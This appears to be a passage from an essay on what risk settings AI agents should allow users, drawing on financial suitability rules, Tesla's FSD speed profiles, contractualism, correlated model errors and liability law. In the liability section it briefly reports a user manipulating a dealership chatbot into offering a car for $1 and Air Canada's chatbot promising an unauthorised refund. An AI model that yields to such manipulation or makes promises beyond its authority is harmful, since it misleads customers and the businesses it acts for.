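Some cautious choices burden other people. A car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it is a hazard. An agent that books three refundable hotel rooms and cancels two the night before protects its user at the hotels' expense. The cautious end of the range therefore needs limits where caution burdens others.

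When only the user bears the consequences, there is little reason to limit how cautious she can be. A user who would swap a 50% chance of 1,000 for a sure 100 gives up 400 on average each time, which is cautious even by the standard of Buchak's outer limit. Her agent should tell her how much she is giving up on average, then do as she asks.

### What an adviser may do for a willing client

Financial regulators have long had to decide how much risk a professional may take for someone who wants it. The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires advisers and portfolio managers to consider a client's risk tolerance and, separately, her ability to bear losses. Her willingness to risk her savings isn't enough if she can't afford to lose them. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has since 2020 required brokers to have a reasonable basis to believe that an investment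 they recommend to an ordinary customer is in her best interest, given her finances and goals as well as her risk tolerance.

Both sets of rules restrict advice more than they restrict the client. She can often choose to buy an investment that her adviser couldn't recommend. For complex products, a European broker must check whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks and warn her if she doesn't, but she can usually still buy them.

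The same distinction would suit AI agents. An agent told to "grow my savings and be bold" chooses the investments, as an adviser or portfolio manager does, so it should have to consider what its user can afford to lose. An agent told to buy 200 shares of a named company carries out the user's own decision, so its limits can be looser, even though the user's attitude to risk is the same in both cases. Under European rules, an investment firm remains fully responsible for suitability when it uses an automated system.

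A few limits apply no matter how much risk the client is willing to take. European regulators cap the leverage that ordinary investors can use in contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, at 30 times the stake for major currencies and twice the stake for cryptocurrencies. A price move of about 3.3% against the investor wipes out the stake at the first cap, and a move of 50% does so at the second. Regulators base these caps on how much prices tend to move, so they don't need to judge anyone's character.

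Suitability rules are a good precedent for risks that users bear themselves, but they were never meant to protect a pedestrian.

### Bolder driving on shared roads

Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises, has a risk setting that does affect other people. The American manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth is the default and drives under the speed limit, while Mad Max is the fastest and changes lanes most often. The car remembers the driver's choice for the next trip. According to Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, owners can now choose a mode but not a maximum speed. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that two of the three profiles in an earlier version let the car roll illegally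 through stops.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so regulators mostly act after a feature is on the road. In October 2025, the US road-safety agency asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver-assistance mode after drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying the driver is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws. The agency had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports cover the whole driver-assistance system, so they don't show how dangerous Mad Max is. Holding the driver responsible doesn't determine how much risk a carmaker should let the driver impose on others.

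European countries require approval first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 and also holds the driver responsible. The approved version let drivers set an offset of up to 50% above the speed limit the car detected. The Finnish regulator, Traficom (2026), reports two justifications for the offset: the car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and Tesla argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom notes that the car doesn't always drive at the higher speed, but that the offset also makes deliberate speeding possible.

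Other responses were harsher. Sweden urged the EU not to approve the system unless it stopped letting cars break speed limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the offset was unlawful. Germany offered to support approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the offset to 10%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

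Tesla then asked for changes along these lines, and the Dutch authority approved them in November, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the highest speed a driver can request has fallen from 75 to 55 km/h. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has 2.25 times as much at 75 as at 50, but 1.21 times as much at 55.

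The offset also resets to zero whenever the car starts, so a driver who wants to speed must choose to on each trip. Developers of other agents could likewise make the most risk-tolerant settings expire.

*Tesla Assisted Driving*, by Jakobi, reports that twelve EU countries had recognized the Dutch approval by early December 2026. Italy was the latest, and Germany had not yet done so. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will expire after six months. Jakobi also reports that everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are needed.

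Safety records can't yet settle how wide the range should be. The Dutch authority RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system without a relevant incident. That distance is long enough to be reassuring about frequent, minor problems but too short to tell us much about deaths. If ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million km, they would have about an 89% chance of driving 24 million km without one. In the United States, a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation to argue that Tesla's safety claims rest on weak and misleading analysis, and also criticizes how the government collects safety data.

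### Risks that nobody agreed to

If a driver's own tolerance can't set the limit, perhaps the limit should be one that everybody could accept. Contractualism takes this approach, holding that a rule is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Some contractualists judge a risky activity by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, the benefit of being able to travel can justify each person's small chance of being hit by a car, even though somebody will be hit.

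People's differing attitudes to risk make such an agreement hard to reach. Suppose a risk-neutral person would accept an extra yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 100,000 for quicker trips. The p-squared user gives a risk this small about twice the weight, so she would accept only about 1 in 200,000, even if she valued her life and her time exactly as he does. Someone at Buchak's outer limit of reasonable caution, with the same smooth risk function as before, would accept only about 1 in 260,000. Both of these cautious people have grounds to reject a rule that allows 1 in 100,000.

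*Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that two contractualist approaches ignore the variety of people's risk preferences, so some people could reasonably reject the thresholds these approaches set. It proposes adjusting for these preferences by calculating a population average.

An average reflects what people want, but everyone more cautious than average can still object. This is like choosing a single default for users who disagree, except that a pedestrian can't change the setting or stop using the product. That is a good reason to set the limit on the cautious side of the average. But roads need a single standard, and nobody could drive if the most cautious person could veto every risk.

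Even a limit that everyone accepts will leave some people injured. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that what society owes to blameless people who are severely harmed by risky but very useful activities depends on which version of contractualism one accepts. A developer can more easily justify offering a bolder setting if someone is certain to compensate the people it hurts.

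### Keeping pace and failing together

Risk-seeking agents can also force cautious people to change their behavior. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the speed limit, and cautious drivers speed up because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. They expect something similar if many risk-seeking agents enter a market, where speculation could drive up prices and force others to take risks they dislike or stay out.

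The same thing could happen with concert tickets. If 300 people want 100 tickets and all of them check the refund terms first, each has about a one-in-three chance. If 100 of them switch to agents that buy instantly without checking, those 100 get every ticket and the other 200 get none. The cautious buyers haven't lost any money, so a limit on financial losses wouldn't protect them. They can only give up on the concert or stop checking too. This is still an argument from analogy, but Tesla's speed offset shows how a product can pass on the pressure to match others. Tesla's case for it is that a car should be able to keep up with traffic. A cap tied to the posted limit keeps cars from pushing the pace ever higher as they follow one another.

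At scale, many copies of an agent can also fail at the same moment. Suppose a million users each face a 1% chance of losing 50. If their losses are independent, about 10,000 users will lose, and compensating them will cost about 500,000. If one event decides all the results, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses and a 1% chance that everybody does, in which case compensation would cost 50 million. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, so any limit on individual users would allow both or forbid both. Pooling gains and losses, which could make bold agents acceptable to cautious users, also fails when everyone loses together.

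Evidence suggests that agents from different companies could act alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

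Models from different companies may also have similar risk attitudes. When Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose for a person, those from four companies valued the 1,000 gamble almost identically. The study's coarse price list exaggerates the agreement, and results from a coin-toss gamble don't show how agents would behave in a falling market. But if many agents sell at about the same price, their sales push the price down and trigger more sales. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to past "flash crashes" in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs.

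One argument against making the permitted range too narrow is that if users have different settings, their agents will sell at different prices and are less likely to start a rush to sell. A developer that moves everyone toward one moderate setting may make the group more fragile, even though each agent looks safer. The developer should test what happens when all its agents receive the same bad news, and limit the total they can stake on one event.

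### Who answers for the losses

Under current law, responsibility depends on the kind of loss. A user generally has to pay for what her agent buys. Nearly every US state has adopted a law that lets software agents form contracts even if no person has reviewed the terms. So a user who chose a bold setting and ended up with a ticket she can't use will find it hard to argue that she never agreed to buy it.

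A company can be bound by what its agent tells customers. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. But a car dealership didn't have to honor its chatbot's offer of a car for $1, because a user had manipulated the chatbot into making it. Clatterbuck and colleagues, who describe both cases, expect a patchwork of rulings for the foreseeable future.

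Much of developers' liability in the EU will depend on whether a loss is physical or financial. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. Victims have to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A pedestrian injured by defective driving software could use them against its maker, but a user whose agent gambled away her savings would have to rely on her contract, financial regulation or a negligence claim.

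Different national laws can justify different permitted ranges, as they already do for Tesla's speed settings. Such legal limits are easier to defend than defaults based on national temperament, and they should depend on where the harm would occur. A car that crosses a border should obey the rules that protect people on the new road, but the crossing should not change how much risk an agent takes with the owner's own money.

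A developer could avoid the complexity by applying the strictest country's rules everywhere. This is reasonable for dangers to other people, because a few minutes' delay usually matters little by comparison. But for risks that users bear alone, it would let one cautious government decide for people all over the world. A developer's duty of care also still applies where laws are weak or no regulator has set a limit.

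### A scheme of limits

A permitted range can depend on three facts about an action: who would bear the loss, how large it could be, and whether anyone could undo it. The scheme below is for a user with 5,000 in easily accessible savings. A loss is how much worse off she could end up than if the agent had taken the safest available option.

| Who bears the loss | Largest possible loss | If it can be undone | If it can't be undone |
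|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Up to 50 (1%) | Follow her setting | Follow her setting |
| The user | 50 to 500 (1–10%) | Follow her setting | State the odds and ask once |
| The user | Over 500 | State the odds and ask once | Act only if she asks for this particular risk, and wait a day if possible |
| People who share the money | Any | Follow the most cautious person's setting | Get everyone's approval |
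| Anyone else | Any | Follow a fixed standard | Follow a fixed standard with a wider safety margin |

The percentages are a matter of judgment, but there is a reason to make the rules stricter as losses grow. A user with logarithmic utility would accept a coin flip that might lose her 1% of her savings if she stood to gain just over 1%. To risk 10% she would want a possible gain of about 11%, and to risk half she would want a chance to double her money. Her attitude to risk hardly affects small decisions, so the agent needn't interrupt her about them, but misjudging it becomes expensive when the possible loss is large.

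The agent should add up losses over a month, because twelve bets of 45 could cost her 540 even though each is below the lowest threshold. Some losses have no price, so the agent should put the loss of a family's only copy of its photographs in the "over 500" row and make a backup before deleting anything. OpenAI already asks its models to prefer reversible actions in this way. Dhoot and colleagues tested a separate proposal to make AIs risk-averse about their own resources. That proposal is a safeguard against misaligned agents and doesn't determine how much risk users may choose for themselves.

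The scheme leaves room for people in unusual situations. The tenant who is short of rent can still gamble his own money, because no row forbids it. He only has to ask for that particular gamble, and the agent can skip the day's wait because the rent is due tomorrow.

In the bottom row, however, the user's setting can't loosen the standard. Suppose a user is in a self-driving car and late for a flight. Her agent can spend 20 on a toll road that may or may not save time, because only she would lose the money. But it can't drive at 75 km/h past a school where the limit is 50, however much risk she is willing to take.
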